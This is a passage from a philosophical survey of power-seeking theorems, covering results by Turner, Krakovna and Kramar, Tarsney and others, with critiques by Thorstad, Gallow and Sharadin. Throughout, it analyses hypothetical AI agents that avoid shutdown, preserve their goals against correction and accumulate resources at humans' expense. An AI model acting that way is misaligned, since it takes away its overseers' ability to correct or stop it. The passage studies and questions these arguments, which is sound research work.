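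"Most" has the same meaning as in the two-door case. The majority has to hold among the permutations of every reward function, not just on average. It requires only that at least as many permutations favour one side as the other, so "most" can mean exactly half.

Two of the theorems hold at every discount rate:

- **The power theorem.** If the visit distributions available from state s contain a copy of those available from state s′, then s has at least as much power as s′ under most permutations of any distribution over rewards.
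- **The options theorem.** Suppose the visit distributions available after action a contain a copy of those available after action a′, and the agent can't reach the states involved by any other action. Then at least as many permutations of any reward function favour a as favour a′.

An action can lead to more power than another and still be less likely to be optimal. Turner and colleagues give an environment with two actions, where the one that leads to more power (3/4 against 2/3) is a detour for most reward functions, so it is optimal with a probability of only 1/3, against 2/3 for the other.

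The options theorem implies that going right tends to be better than going left, but not that either room tends to be better than shutdown. With γ at 0.9, the shutdown state has a total of 9, but an agent that enters a room must spend a step at the entrance, so no state in the room can have a total above 8.1. No exchange of states can therefore turn the shutdown distribution into one from a room, so the theorem's condition fails.

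The philosopher David Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, nevertheless writes that the ranking of right over left over shutdown holds at any discount rate. Counting cases shows that it can fail. Give one of the eight states a reward of 0 and the rest a reward of 1. Going left is strictly better than shutdown if the 0 is on the shutdown state. Shutdown is strictly better than going left if the 0 is on the left entrance or on the lower left state, the only state in that room where the agent can stay. In the other five cases the two are equally good. So shutdown is strictly better in two cases and going left in only one, for any γ strictly between 0 and 1.

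Turner and colleagues make their claim about shutdown only for agents that maximise average reward over unlimited time. Such an agent's average reward depends only on the states it keeps visiting. The theorem they call their main result restates the options theorem for these long-run patterns. It implies that, for any given state, the agent does at least as well under most reward functions by ending up somewhere else. Shutdown is one such state, and an agent that enters it can't leave, so most reward functions favour staying out of it. In the example with a single 0, the entrance no longer matters and the count between left and shutdown becomes one to one.

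This is a narrower result than "most goals favour avoiding shutdown", and it rests on several assumptions about the agent and its environment.

### Finite states and optimal policies

Counting permutations only works with finitely many states. With infinitely many, there can be infinitely many permutations on each side, and neither side outnumbers the other. We would then need a probability distribution over goals instead of a count, and a reason for choosing that distribution. A defender could answer that we can describe any real environment with finitely many states if we limit the precision. That seems fair, but the size of the majority may then depend on the precision, as it did with the list of drinks.

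The assumption that the agent's policy is optimal matters more. Turner and colleagues defend it by pointing out that research on reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from rewards, aims to bring policies closer to the optimum. But an example in their appendix suggests that getting closer may not be enough. An agent can go left or right, and at each step it has an astronomically large number of actions. On the left, half of the actions lead to one outcome and half to another. On the right, one action leads to a third outcome, one to a fourth, and all the rest to a fifth.

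The right side offers three outcomes and the left side two, so by the power theorem the right side tends to have more power. But an agent that learns by trial and error will almost certainly never find the two rare actions, so in practice it can reach two outcomes on the left and only one on the right. The researchers define a version of power based on the policies an agent knows, and by that measure the agent gains power by going left. Dropping the assumption can therefore reverse the conclusion as well as weaken it.

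### Rewards on states, and shutdown without an exit

The theorems attach rewards to states. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, a follow-up by Turner and Tadepalli (2022), shows how much depends on this with an example from the video game Montezuma's Revenge. The player starts with five possible actions, one of which is to climb down a ladder. Suppose every other action is fatal. If the reward depends on where the agent ends up, most reward functions favour climbing down, since a dead player can't reach any of the other rooms. If the reward depends only on the agent's first action, the same method of counting favours death, because a fatal action is best in four out of five permutations of the rewards.

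Turner and Tadepalli reply that an agent whose goals concern its immediate actions is less worrying but also less useful. This is reasonable, because people mostly want machines that bring about outcomes. But many useful goals also depend on how an outcome came about. For example, a designer may want to reward shutdown only if somebody asked for it. If we put this information into the state, we get at least two shutdown states instead of one and have to redo the count.

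The theorem about shutdown also assumes that the agent cannot leave the shutdown state. Turner and colleagues note that task descriptions often represent shutdown that way. Real machines, however, can often start again. Another of their results shows that if an agent can move between two states in a single step in either direction, the power of the two states differs by at most (c − b)(1 − γ), where b and c are the lowest and highest possible rewards. With rewards between 0 and 1 and γ at 0.99, the difference is at most 0.01. An agent that could switch itself back on in one step would therefore lose almost no power by being off.

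After a shutdown, somebody else usually decides whether the machine starts again, and may change its goals first. Modelling shutdown as a permanent state is therefore reasonable in some cases, such as deleting a system, but poor in others, such as pausing it overnight. A critic can accept the theorem for deletion and still ask why a machine should resist a pause.

### What permutations say about a particular agent

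The assumption that has drawn the most philosophical criticism is that every permutation of a reward function has equal standing. Thorstad considers an agent in the eight-state environment that values shutdown at 3, the two states inside the left room at 2 each, the two inside the right room at 1 each, and the start and the entrances at 0. This agent shuts itself down. Swapping the 3 with one of the 1s makes it go right, and swapping the 3 with one of the 2s makes it go left.

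These eight values have 1,680 distinct arrangements. For an agent that maximises average reward, shutdown is the single best ending in 321 of them, or about 19%. Thorstad objects that the other 81% give no information about what this agent will do, because it maximises its own values and not permutations of them.

The permutations could still matter if the agent might easily have ended up with a different one. We would then be lucky that it accepts shutdown, and if we trained many similar agents, we should expect many of them to avoid it. Thorstad thinks this is the most natural reading of the argument, but he rejects it, using his own values as an example. He values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping these values would make him a robber, but he denies that he could easily have had the swapped values, even with different parents and a different upbringing.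 Adding blackmail at −150 and murder at −500 gives 24 permutations, and a crime is the best option in 18 of them, but the longer list doesn't make him any more likely to commit one.

The comparison supports the earlier point that a count of permutations isn't a probability, but it is less helpful for estimating the probability. We know how people usually turn out because we have a long record of how upbringing and biology have shaped a great many of them. Whether training shapes an AI system's values as reliably is the point in dispute, and someone who expects training to fail frequently will deny that the two cases are alike.

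Thorstad also offers some direct evidence. He asked the language model GPT-4o what it would do if its sole aim were to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and whether it would infect everybody with tumours to speed up research. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons, which is evidence that it understands what people want. Turner's doctoral thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), had already answered arguments of this kind by saying that an AI may know what we want without doing it. Thorstad also distinguishes moral understanding from moral motivation, and the model's answer is much weaker evidence of motivation.

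The thesis also shows where the count can mislead. It describes the theorems as suggesting that, because most agent goals conflict with ours, an agent "would very probably resist correction". The step from "most" to "very probably" depends entirely on the assumption of equal standing. The paper by Turner and colleagues is more cautious, stating that the results do not prove that superintelligent agents will seek power. Turner later became more critical of this work.

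### Leaving out the designers

An earlier paper by Thorstad (2024), *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, makes a related objection, which he calls designer neutrality. We want to know what is likely to happen given the choices designers will make, but the theorems establish what holds for most reward functions when nobody has made any choices. At most, this shows that designers should take care.

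Thorstad considers two ways of giving the permutations a role. The first is to treat them as the agent's own uncertainty about what is rewarding. But an agent that maximises expected reward has already included that uncertainty in its probabilities, so it has no reason to consider permutations as well. The second is to treat them as ways in which the agent's designers or environment could easily have been different. That amounts to assuming that designers have little control over which goals an agent gets, and Thorstad says this assumption needs an argument.

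Turner and colleagues partly accept the point. They offer the count as a guide for when we have no other information, and they treat designers' efforts as such information, though they suspect that good reward functions may be hard to specify. The count is therefore a starting point for an estimate. In Thorstad's example, 19% might be a fair guess if training had almost no influence on whether an agent values shutdown, but it quickly becomes irrelevant if training has a strong influence. The remaining disagreement is about how much control training gives designers, which the theorems contain no information about.

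### Very capable and very simple agents

Thorstad also complains of a "wise fool" problem. The argument about AI risk requires an agent clever enough to take control from humans who are actively resisting, but the theorems represent this agent with a list of states, a number for each, and a rule for maximising the total. He notes that psychologists use such models to explain much of animal behaviour but consider them badly incomplete for humans, who also reason with complex representations. An advanced system might likewise think about the reasons for and against being shut down, instead of assigning shutdown a single number.

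A good reply to part of this criticism is that a simple model can describe an agent whose thinking is complex. If an agent reflects at length and ends up with a consistent ranking of outcomes, a reward function may describe its choices well, however it arrived at the ranking.

The reply leaves the permutations open to objection. When an agent's values come from reasons, they depend on each other. An agent that disvalues harm to people will give a low value to every state in which people come to harm. Moving one of those values to the top while leaving the others in place would give the agent an odd exception to its principles, yet the proofs treat the result as just as good a candidate as any other. The objection about simple agents is therefore strongest as a reason to doubt that all permutations have equal standing.

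Thorstad raises two further objections, which later parts discuss. The first is that avoiding shutdown is a weaker conclusion than disempowering humanity. The second is that the count would reverse if the shut-down agent had many harmless states to visit, which he calls Dreamland.

### Regions and resources

Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares (2015) proposed an older model that doesn't use permutations. As Thorstad describes it, the universe consists of finitely many regions. At each step the agent divides its resources among the regions and takes an action in each, and some actions produce new resources. The agent's utility is the sum of its utilities for all regions over all steps.

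A plan for a region is a "cheap lunch" if it always returns at least the resources the agent put in and sometimes returns more. If the agent doesn't care what happens in a region, and a cheap lunch there would let it gain utility elsewhere, then every optimal strategy extracts resources from that region. If the agent does care about the region, but its utility there can vary by at most c, the same holds if the gain elsewhere is greater than c.

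Benson-Tilsen and Soares illustrate this with regions made of bits, which can be unspent, spent or disordered. Burning an unspent bit makes it disordered and releases a unit of energy, which can turn a spent bit back into an unspent one. The agent values each unspent bit by the weight it gives that bit's region. Suppose the region where humans live has a weight of 1 and another region has a weight of 2. The agent loses 1 for each bit it burns in the human region and gains 2 by restoring a bit in the other, so it keeps burning bits there as long as the other region has spent bits to restore. If the weights were swapped, the agent would burn the other region's bits to restore bits in the human region.

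Thorstad objects that the weight comes from outside the model. Presumably the designers set it, and nothing in the model explains why they would set it low. Benson-Tilsen and Soares argue that the agent will interfere with the human region whatever the weight, since with a high weight it will rearrange the region to contain many unspent bits. They say human preferences are too complicated to be satisfied by this rearrangement. Thorstad answers that such claims about human preferences go beyond the theorems.

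Thorstad is right about that, though a high weight wouldn't solve the whole problem. It would stop the agent from draining the region for the sake of others, but it wouldn't ensure that the agent values the same things there as the inhabitants do. The model takes both the weight and the utility function as given, so we can't use it to estimate how likely designers are to get either right. Thorstad also suggests some fixes, such as limiting how much utility the agent can gain or having it avoid actions that people would probably judge catastrophic. The model doesn't establish whether anyone could implement these in an advanced system.

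### Dropping the assumption of optimality

Turner and Tadepalli tried to extend the permutation argument to agents that aren't optimal. They consider any procedure that takes a parameter, such as a reward function, and gives the agent's probability of reaching an outcome in set A and its probability of reaching one in set B. The procedure is *retargetable* from A to B if there is a permutation that turns every parameter setting favouring A into one favouring B.

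Turner and Tadepalli's first example is Pac-Man. The player can run into a ghost and die (set A), or survive and reach a cherry or an apple (set B). If the values 10, 5 and 0 are assigned to the three outcomes, a player that maximises value survives in four of the six permutations, as in the two-door case. A player that picks one of the three outcomes at random also survives more often than not, and so does a program that reads a number from 1 to 6 and dies only if the number is 1. Neither maximises anything, yet both are retargetable from death to survival. A player that always runs into the ghost, which Turner and Tadepalli call "stubborn", is not retargetable, because changing its parameter doesn't affect what it does.

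Their main theorem gives a lower bound on the size of the majority. Suppose n different permutations each turn every setting that favours A into one that favours B, the new settings are all allowed, and no two of them are the same. Then at least n times as many settings favour B as favour A, because each setting that favours A has n partners of its own that favour B.

The theorem also applies to some learning procedures. One of them tries the five opening moves in Montezuma's Revenge, usually choosing the one that has done best so far and sometimes a random one, and then settles on the move with the highest estimated reward. Although this procedure sometimes settles on the wrong move, Turner and Tadepalli prove that permutations favouring climbing down are outnumbered at least four to one by those favouring one of the other four moves.

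Turner and Tadepalli no longer need an optimal policy, and their main theorem doesn't require a finite environment, though they don't see how to apply it to infinite environments that the agent can only partly observe. They require retargetability instead, and argue informally that advanced systems will have it. DQN, a learning algorithm from 2015, explores too poorly to leave the first room of Montezuma's Revenge, whatever reward it is given. Go-Explore, from 2021, explores far better, and different rewards can presumably send it to different places. They expect better algorithms to be more retargetable in general, because a useful training method has to work for many tasks. On this view, a lack of capability explains why the agents of 2022 didn't resist shutdown.

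The weak point is the inference from a training method's ability to produce agents for many tasks to its ability to produce agents that resist shutdown. A useful method has to produce agents that clean rooms or write reports, depending on the reward, but it doesn't have to produce agents that resist shutdown under some rewards. A developer who trains a system to accept shutdown whatever its task wants the reward to change the task but not the response to shutdown. Turner and Tadepalli can accept this, because they list systems that aren't retargetable among the cases their results don't cover. But a defender then has to show that the developer's attempt will fail, and the theorem can't help with that.

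The theorem's requirement that the new settings are "allowed" can account for what designers would choose. If we allow only the reward functions that a competent designer might choose, swapping the value of shutdown with the value of some disaster would usually produce a function that isn't allowed, so the theorem would not establish a majority. Allowing every function brings back the assumption that all permutations have equal standing.

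### Restricting the goals to those that fit training

Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, restrict the allowed goals in a natural way. They assume that a trained agent learns a goal, represented as a reward function that may differ from the one used in training. They also assume that this goal is drawn at random from the *training-compatible* set, which contains the reward functions for which the agent's behaviour in training was optimal.

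One example is CoinRun, a game in which the coin was always at the end of the level during training, so the agent's behaviour fit the goal of reaching the coin and the goal of reaching the end equally well. When researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and ran to the end.

In the theorem, the agent faces a new situation where it can either shut down or carry on. It hasn't encountered the shutdown state in training, or any of the states it could reach by carrying on. Changing the rewards of these states doesn't affect how well a goal fits the training, so we can permute the rewards freely without leaving the set of training-compatible goals.

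Krakovna and Kramar also change how shutdown is rewarded. The agent collects the shutdown reward only once, but collects another state's reward every time it returns there. Suppose γ is 0.9 and the agent can move directly to a state with reward 1 and stay there, for a total discounted reward of 10. If shutdown has a reward of 5, the agent avoids it. In the original eight-state environment, the same agent would have shut down and collected the 5 at every step. For any fixed shutdown reward, an agent that can keep returning to a state with positive reward will avoid shutdown if γ is close enough to 1.

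If shutdown is optimal, its reward must be higher than that of every state the agent can return to often enough. Swapping that reward with the reward of any of those states makes the agent do better by carrying on. With n such states there are n different swaps, so by Turner and Tadepalli's theorem the agent does better by avoiding shutdown under at least n out of n + 1 training-compatible goals, or at least 90% of them if there are nine such states.

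The argument needs rewards that are never negative, because an agent that loses reward at every step does best to stop as soon as it can. Suppose shutdown has a reward of −1 and every other state has a reward of −2. The agent shuts down, because remaining in any other state would give it a total reward of −20. If we exchange shutdown's reward with that of another state, shutting down gives a total of −2 and remaining in the other state gives −10, so the agent still shuts down.

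Unlike Turner and colleagues' result, this one doesn't give equal standing to goals that conflict with the agent's training, which is a real improvement. It still assumes that the agent acts optimally for its learned goal, and it adds the assumptions of the random draw, non-negative rewards, a high enough γ, and a new situation from which the agent can't reach any state it saw in training. Krakovna and Kramar list these among their simplifying assumptions.

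The random draw seems to me the hardest of these assumptions to defend. The two goals in CoinRun assign values to new levels by features those levels share with old ones, such as a coin or an end point. The training-compatible set also contains every goal that matches one of these in training but assigns arbitrary values to everything new. There are vastly more of those, so a random draw would almost always pick one, but the CoinRun agent didn't learn a goal of that kind. Krakovna and Kramar at first describe a goal as a set of favoured and disfavoured features, then, for simplicity, replace it with a list of rewards. If goals depend on features, swapping the rewards of two new states will often change the rewards of familiar states too, and the new goal may no longer fit the training. The agent could still be unsafe, because it could have learned the wrong features, as it did in CoinRun,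 but counting goals can't show which features it learned.

*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) argues that results that depend on substantial assumptions about an agent's goals or environment can give only limited support to instrumental convergence as a general thesis, because Bostrom's claim was about a wide range of both. Thorstad, by contrast, asks for more assumptions about how agents learn, so that the results apply to how a given agent will behave. A single theorem is unlikely to satisfy both demands. The narrower kind is more useful for deciding whether to deploy a particular system, as long as somebody has checked its assumptions against the way the system was trained.

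## Different formal definitions of power and instrumental convergence

The power-seeking theorems give one exact version of instrumental convergence. Philosophers have since proposed others, some of which are true and some false. One difficulty is that Bostrom's own statement of the thesis contains two claims. The first is that having certain things, such as resources, would make an agent more likely to achieve its final goal, for a wide range of goals and situations. The second, which he says follows from the first, is that those things are "likely to be pursued by many intelligent agents".

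### Three claims under one name

Thorstad calls the claim about what would help an agent *goal realisation* and the claim about what agents will do *goal pursuit*. Goal pursuit is harder to establish, because an agent usually has several goals and may not sacrifice the rest for one of them. Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law.

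The argument that power-seeking AI could be catastrophic depends on a still stronger claim, which Thorstad calls *catastrophic goal pursuit*: a wide range of intelligent agents are likely to pursue instrumental goals such as power to a degree that would, if they succeeded, permanently disempower humanity. Most people want a salary, for example, but few would rob a bank and hardly anyone tries to take over the world. So we can know that an agent will want some power without knowing how much it will want or what it will do to get it.

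Several later writers define instrumental convergence only in terms of goal realisation, so accepting the thesis as they define it does not mean accepting any claim about how agents will behave.

### Premise shifting

Thorstad uses the term *premise shifting* for the mistake of treating a theorem that supports one claim as if it supported another. His example is the work of Turner and colleagues on shutdown. In the argument about catastrophe, he says, the claim that AI systems avoid shutdown answers the objection that we could switch off a system trying to disempower us. It gives no reason to think that any system will try, which is what the claim of catastrophic goal pursuit was meant to establish.

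Turner and colleagues proved slightly more than this suggests. Their theorem isn't limited to agents that are trying to take over, so within its model it supports the claim that agents tend to avoid the shutdown state. But avoiding shutdown is still far from disempowering humanity, since a machine could avoid shutdown by doing its job so well that nobody wants to switch it off.

Turner and colleagues conjecture that very patient optimal agents will also tend to accumulate resources at the expense of other agents. Thorstad considers two ways to get from their theorems to this conjecture. The first is that agents like to keep their options open, and that doing so requires taking resources from humans. But getting rid of humans would also close off some options, such as any that involve dealing with them. The second is that the theorems show agents seeking power. But in the theorems, an agent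 has power when it is well placed to achieve its goals, whatever they are. An agent that wants to save the whales seeks power in this sense by putting itself in a good position to save them. Whether that harms anybody depends on the agent's goals, which the theorems don't specify.

### Drawing an agent's desires at random

In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow tests goal pursuit directly by asking what we could predict about the choices of a superintelligent agent, Sia, if we knew nothing about her desires. Like Thorstad, he thinks that goal pursuit doesn't follow from goal realisation. He gives the example that being a billionaire would help him, but he won't try to become one because it would take too much time and probably wouldn't work. Some reply that such pursuits would have few drawbacks for a superintelligence. Gallow answers that a drawback is something the agent doesn't want, so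 they are assuming something about what Sia wants.

His model has a finite number of ways the world could turn out, which he calls worlds. Each world gets a number for how well it satisfies Sia's desires, and we draw these numbers at random under three conditions:

- The expected number is the same for every world.
- Each number is as likely to be a given amount above this average as the same amount below it.
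- Learning the numbers for some worlds gives no information about the others.

Sia then maximises expected utility. Gallow proves that in any one-off choice between two acts with different expected consequences, Sia is equally likely to prefer either.

The two-door case with the coin shows why. The values 3, 2 and 0 gave a majority for the left door, and 3, 1 and 0 gave an equally large majority for the right. If we replace each value v with 3 − v, the first set turns into the second and every preference between the doors reverses. Gallow's conditions make each assignment as likely as its mirror image, so the two majorities cancel. The same mirroring works for any two acts.

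With three or more acts, some can be more likely than others to be the best choice. Suppose Sia can make tea, make coffee, or press a button that selects one of ten thousand other drinks at random, and that we draw the values of all the drinks from the same distribution. The button's expected utility is the average of ten thousand values, so it will almost certainly be close to the distribution's mean. The button is the best choice only if tea and coffee both fall below that mean, which happens about a quarter of the time. Tea and coffee are each the best choice about three eighths of the time.

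Gallow proves a general version of this for values drawn from a single normal distribution (a bell curve). If an act leads to different worlds with probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, our uncertainty about its expected utility is proportional to √(p₁² + p₂² + …). This quantity is 1 for an act whose result is certain and gets smaller as the result becomes less certain. An act with a wider spread of possible expected utilities is more likely to have either the highest or the lowest expected utility. Gallow also proves that Sia chooses any given act out of n with a probability of at least 1/2ⁿ⁻¹. With three acts this minimum is a quarter, and the probability that Sia chooses the button is close to it.

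Both results require that each world could result from at most one of the acts. Gallow calls such decisions "grand world" decisions and thinks real decisions are like this, because a full description of what happens includes what the agent did.

The second bias is towards keeping one's desires. Suppose Sia can either keep her present desires and then choose between tea and coffee, or change them in a way that guarantees she makes tea. She might value tea differently depending on whether she changed her desires to get it, so there are three possible results. This has the same structure as the original two-door case, so with values from the same distribution she keeps her desires two times out of three. Gallow expects a similar bias in many other decisions, though not all.

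Sia is also biased towards choices that lead to more choices. Suppose somebody offers her a different prize on each of ten days, and the game ends when she takes one. The first prize is the best of the ten only one time in ten, so she waits on the first day nine times out of ten.

### Why Gallow doesn't count these biases as power-seeking

Most of the items on Bostrom's list don't follow from these biases. When an agent improves its own intelligence, its later choices become harder to foresee, so if anything the bias against leaving things to chance works against self-improvement. Eliminating humans might leave an agent with fewer choices, because their actions force it to make decisions.

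Gallow also argues that a bias towards having more choices isn't a bias towards survival. Suppose Sia can take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette with a one-in-six chance of death. If she survives, she faces the same choice again. All but one of her plans begin with a round of roulette, so with random desires and many possible rounds, she will probably play.

He adds that something can be more likely than the alternatives and still be unlikely. If we ask people to pick a number between one and a billion, more of them will pick 500,000,000 than 456,034, but hardly anybody will pick either.

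The roulette example separates survival from having more choices, but partly because it leaves out the fact that survival normally brings more choices. In the game, an agent that takes the safe option stays alive but has nothing further to decide. The example also gives each way of dying its own random value, so Sia is as likely to want a particular death as to dislike it.

A broader objection is that Gallow's third condition removes much of what makes resources useful. Money is useful for getting tea because a tea drinker values tea about the same however they paid for it. If the value of tea bought with a fortune is unrelated to the value of tea bought with small change, a fortune isn't much use as a means to tea. Gallow could answer that grouping worlds together in this way assumes something about Sia's desires, when we were supposed to know nothing about them. It does, but treating every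 world as unrelated to every other is also a substantial assumption, and it describes an agent quite unlike anything with a recognisable goal.

### What it takes to promote a goal

Sharadin, in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, questions whether even goal realisation is true in the form the argument needs. Bostrom claims that acquiring vast resources would promote almost any goal. This most naturally means that acquiring them would make the goal more likely to be achieved, but then we have to specify more likely than what.

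Two possible definitions of when an act promotes a goal face counterexamples. On the first, an act promotes a goal if it makes the goal more likely than doing nothing would. If a job applicant will get the job unless he annoys the department, he can get it by doing nothing, yet doing nothing can't make the job more likely than doing nothing does. The second definition compares an act with not doing that act. An applicant might be able to guarantee himself the job by writing to either the head of department or the dean, and he would write to the dean if he didn't write to the head. Writing to the head then makes the job no more likely than not writing to the head would, so the definition absurdly implies that writing to the head doesn't promote his goal.

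Sharadin avoids these problems by comparing each act with a specific alternative. For example, writing to the head promotes the applicant's goal compared with writing to somebody hostile, but not compared with writing to the dean.

Whether Bostrom's claim is plausible depends on the alternative to acquiring extreme resources. If the alternative is acquiring none, the claim is plausible, but Sharadin points out that it should worry us only if agents often face that choice. We could prevent that by guaranteeing every agent a modest income. If the alternative is acquiring moderate resources, the claim would be alarming if true, but it is false for many goals. For example, someone who wants a stick of gum can buy it as easily with a dollar as with a million.

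A defender might reply that the dollar could get lost or the shop could be shut, so a million makes success slightly more certain. That would give an agent that cared only about the gum some reason to want the million. But the reason may be very weak, and getting a million dollars takes effort and carries risks, so the reply doesn't establish that the agent will try to get it.

Bostrom's argument works better for goals without an upper limit. An agent that wants to calculate as many digits of pi as possible can always use another computer. But Sharadin objects that the argument is supposed to work whatever the agent wants, so Bostrom can't assume that superintelligent agents will mostly have goals like this. Sharadin also argues that a different account of promotion, based on how closely the world comes to match the goal, doesn't support Bostrom's conclusion either.

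### Whether a rational agent keeps its goals

Bostrom's list also includes preserving one's own goals. If somebody changes a tea-making machine's goal to making coffee, it will make less tea, so it seems to have a reason to resist the change. *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* (2025) argues that rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals.

The argument distinguishes taking suitable means to one's ends from having good reasons for the ends themselves. Bostrom's thesis is about the first. Suppose a machine changes its own goal from making tea to making coffee. The timing problem in the paper's title is that the machine no longer wants tea after the change, so when it makes none, it isn't failing to take the means to a goal it has. Changing the goal therefore doesn't violate the requirement to take suitable means to one's ends.

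In a discussion of *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* on the forum LessWrong, one commenter objected that the dispute seemed to be about words. The commenter fears agents that want something the way Gandhi wanted to avoid murder. Gandhi would presumably have refused a pill that would make him a murderer, even though he wouldn't have minded the murders after taking it.

In Gallow's model, too, Sia uses her current desires to decide whether to change them, which is why she usually keeps them. This describes how one kind of agent chooses, so it can be accurate even if rationality doesn't require agents to choose that way. How a machine chooses matters more than what rationality requires of it for predicting whether it will let people correct its goals.

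### Random agents and three grades of convergence

Christian Tarsney is more sympathetic to Bostrom's thesis. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* he defines several versions of it and proves which ones hold. His agent moves through a decision tree in which some branches are chosen by the agent and others are determined by chance. Every path ends in one of finitely many outcomes. When the agent plans what to do at each of its choice points, it in effect chooses a lottery over the outcomes. At each position in the tree, the agent therefore has a set of available lotteries, including any mixtures it can obtain by randomising.

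Tarsney assumes that the agent maximises expected utility, which he treats as the standard account of instrumental rationality. He doubts the arguments that every advanced system will maximise expected utility to avoid being exploited.

A *random agent* in his sense has utilities between 0 and 1, drawn from a distribution that meets three conditions. Every permutation of an assignment of utilities is as likely as the original, no range of assignments has a probability of zero, and the agent has no chance of valuing all outcomes equally. Unlike Gallow, he doesn't assume that the utilities are independent or that they spread evenly around an average. If two options are equally good, the agent picks between them at random.

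Suppose we have a way of ranking positions. Tarsney defines three grades of convergence for it:

- **Weak.** A random agent is at least as likely to choose the higher-ranked of two positions as the lower.
- **Strict.** It is more likely to choose the higher-ranked position.
- **Absolute.** It chooses the higher-ranked position with probability 1.

Each has to hold for every distribution that meets the conditions. These definitions always compare two positions, so they also satisfy Sharadin's demand that we name the alternative.

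### Four definitions of power

On Tarsney's view, an agent has more power when it can bring about a wider range of lotteries. "Wider" can mean at least four things, and the instrumental convergence thesis holds to a different degree for each.

| Definition of power | Position P gives more power than position Q if | Grade of convergence |
|---|---|---|
| Inclusion | P offers every lottery that Q offers, and at least one more | strict, not absolute |
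| Interiority | Q's lotteries all lie inside P's set and away from its edges | absolute |
| Permuted inclusion | after some relabelling of outcomes, P offers every lottery that Q offers, and at least one more | weak only |
| Permuted interiority | after some relabelling of outcomes, Q's lotteries all lie inside P's set and away from its edges | strict, not absolute |

Suppose the possible outcomes are tea, coffee and cocoa. One door offers a choice of tea or coffee, and another offers all three. Agents that like cocoa best take the second door. The others do equally well through either door, so they pick at random. Ignoring ties between drinks, a third of agents with random preferences like cocoa best, and half of the rest also take the second door, so two thirds take it in total. Convergence on the second door is therefore strict but not absolute.

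To illustrate interiority, suppose one door gives each of three drinks with a probability of one third. A second door lets the agent raise the probability of any one drink to 40%, leaving 30% for each of the others. Every agent that isn't indifferent between all three drinks does better through the second door, because it can make its favourite more likely. Tarsney suggests that general-purpose resources such as money or computing power could work like this, if they make an agent a little better at achieving whatever it wants.

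These two definitions leave most real choices unranked, because most choices give up some possibilities to gain others. Suppose one door leads to tea and coffee, and another leads only to cocoa. They have no lottery in common, so neither includes the other. Yet the first door seems to give more power, and it shouldn't matter which drinks are behind which door. The permuted definitions therefore let us relabel the outcomes before comparing.

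### How relabelling weakens the result

With permuted inclusion, however, having more power no longer makes the agent more likely to choose a position. Tarsney proves this with a case where the agent can go up to one lottery or down to a choice between two others.

| | Tea | Coffee | Cocoa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/6 |
| Down, first lottery | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/6 |
| Down, second lottery | 1/6 | 2/3 | 1/6 |

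If we swap the labels "tea" and "coffee", the upper lottery becomes the first of the two lower ones. Going down also offers a second lottery, so it gives more power by permuted inclusion.

Cocoa has the same probability in every lottery, so it doesn't affect the choice. If an agent values tea at t and coffee at c, going up is better than the first lower lottery by (t − c)/6 and better than the second by (t − c)/3. Both differences are positive if the agent prefers tea, so those agents go up, and negative if it prefers coffee, so those agents go down. A random agent is equally likely to do either. The additional lottery only benefits agents that would have gone down anyway.

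Permuted interiority avoids this problem because it requires room to improve in every direction. Suppose going up now gives tea with probability 1/6, coffee with 2/3 and cocoa with 1/6. Going down offers any mixture of three lotteries, which give tea, coffee and cocoa in the proportions 80:10:10, 60:30:10 and 60:10:30. Swapping the labels for tea and coffee turns the upper lottery into the average of these three, which lies inside the lower set.

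Every agent that prefers tea to coffee now goes down, and so do some that slightly prefer coffee. For example, an agent that values tea at 0.9, coffee at 1 and cocoa at 0 gets about 0.82 by going up and 0.84 by going down and taking the second mixture. Agents are equally likely to prefer tea or coffee, so these additional agents mean that a majority goes down. An agent that values only coffee still goes up, because it gets 2/3 there and at most 0.3 by going down, so the convergence is strict but not absolute.

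Tarsney's example for this last point doesn't quite meet his definition. It compares a free choice between two outcomes with a fifty-fifty lottery over two others. The mixtures of two outcomes form a line, which has no interior when there are four outcomes. The proposition is still true, as the coffee drinker shows, but the interior requirement can't be relaxed to fit the example, because the three-lottery case would then return with slightly different numbers.

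### Why no complete ranking works

All four definitions leave some pairs of positions unranked. Tarsney proves that no ranking that covers every pair is even weakly convergent. This includes, for example, ranking positions by the highest probability the agent could give each possible set of outcomes, averaged over all such sets.

Suppose there are four outcomes and two doors. Behind the first door, the agent can rule out one outcome, leaving the other three with a probability of 1/3 each. Behind the second, it can raise one outcome's probability to 1/2, leaving the other three with 1/6 each.

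| Agent's values for the four outcomes | Best result from ruling one out | Best result from raising one |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1, 0 (easy to please) | 1 | 5/6 |
| 1, 0, 0, 0 (hard to please) | 1/3 | 1/2 |

An agent that is easy to please takes the first door because it mainly wants to avoid the one bad outcome, while an agent that is hard to please takes the second because it wants the best chance of the one good outcome.

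Suppose that nearly all random agents are easy to please, with a small probability spread over every other assignment of values so that the distribution meets Tarsney's conditions. A random agent will then almost certainly take the first door. If nearly all are hard to please instead, it will almost certainly take the second. A complete ranking must put one door at least as high as the other. If it puts the first at least as high, it fails when nearly all agents are hard to please. If it puts the second at least as high, it fails when nearly all are easy to please. The proof uses only two doors, so a more sophisticated measure can't avoid the problem.

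The averaging measure gives both doors the same score, 31/48. Even a tie is wrong, because the scores should be equal only if random agents are equally likely to take either door under every permitted distribution, and they are not.

Gallow's conditions, by contrast, make the two doors equally likely. An agent prefers to rule out an outcome exactly when the average of its four values is closer to the highest than to the lowest, and mirroring the values reverses this preference. How likely the agent is to choose each door therefore has a definite answer on only one of the two accounts of what it means to know nothing about an agent's goals, and ignorance alone doesn't decide between them.

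### Is the thesis true by definition?

Gallow objects that some definitions of power make the instrumental convergence thesis true but uninteresting. If power is the ability to pursue one's ends effectively without giving anything up, then it is obviously useful to have. Birthday candles are also useful if having them doesn't require giving anything up, but it doesn't follow that a superintelligence will collect them.

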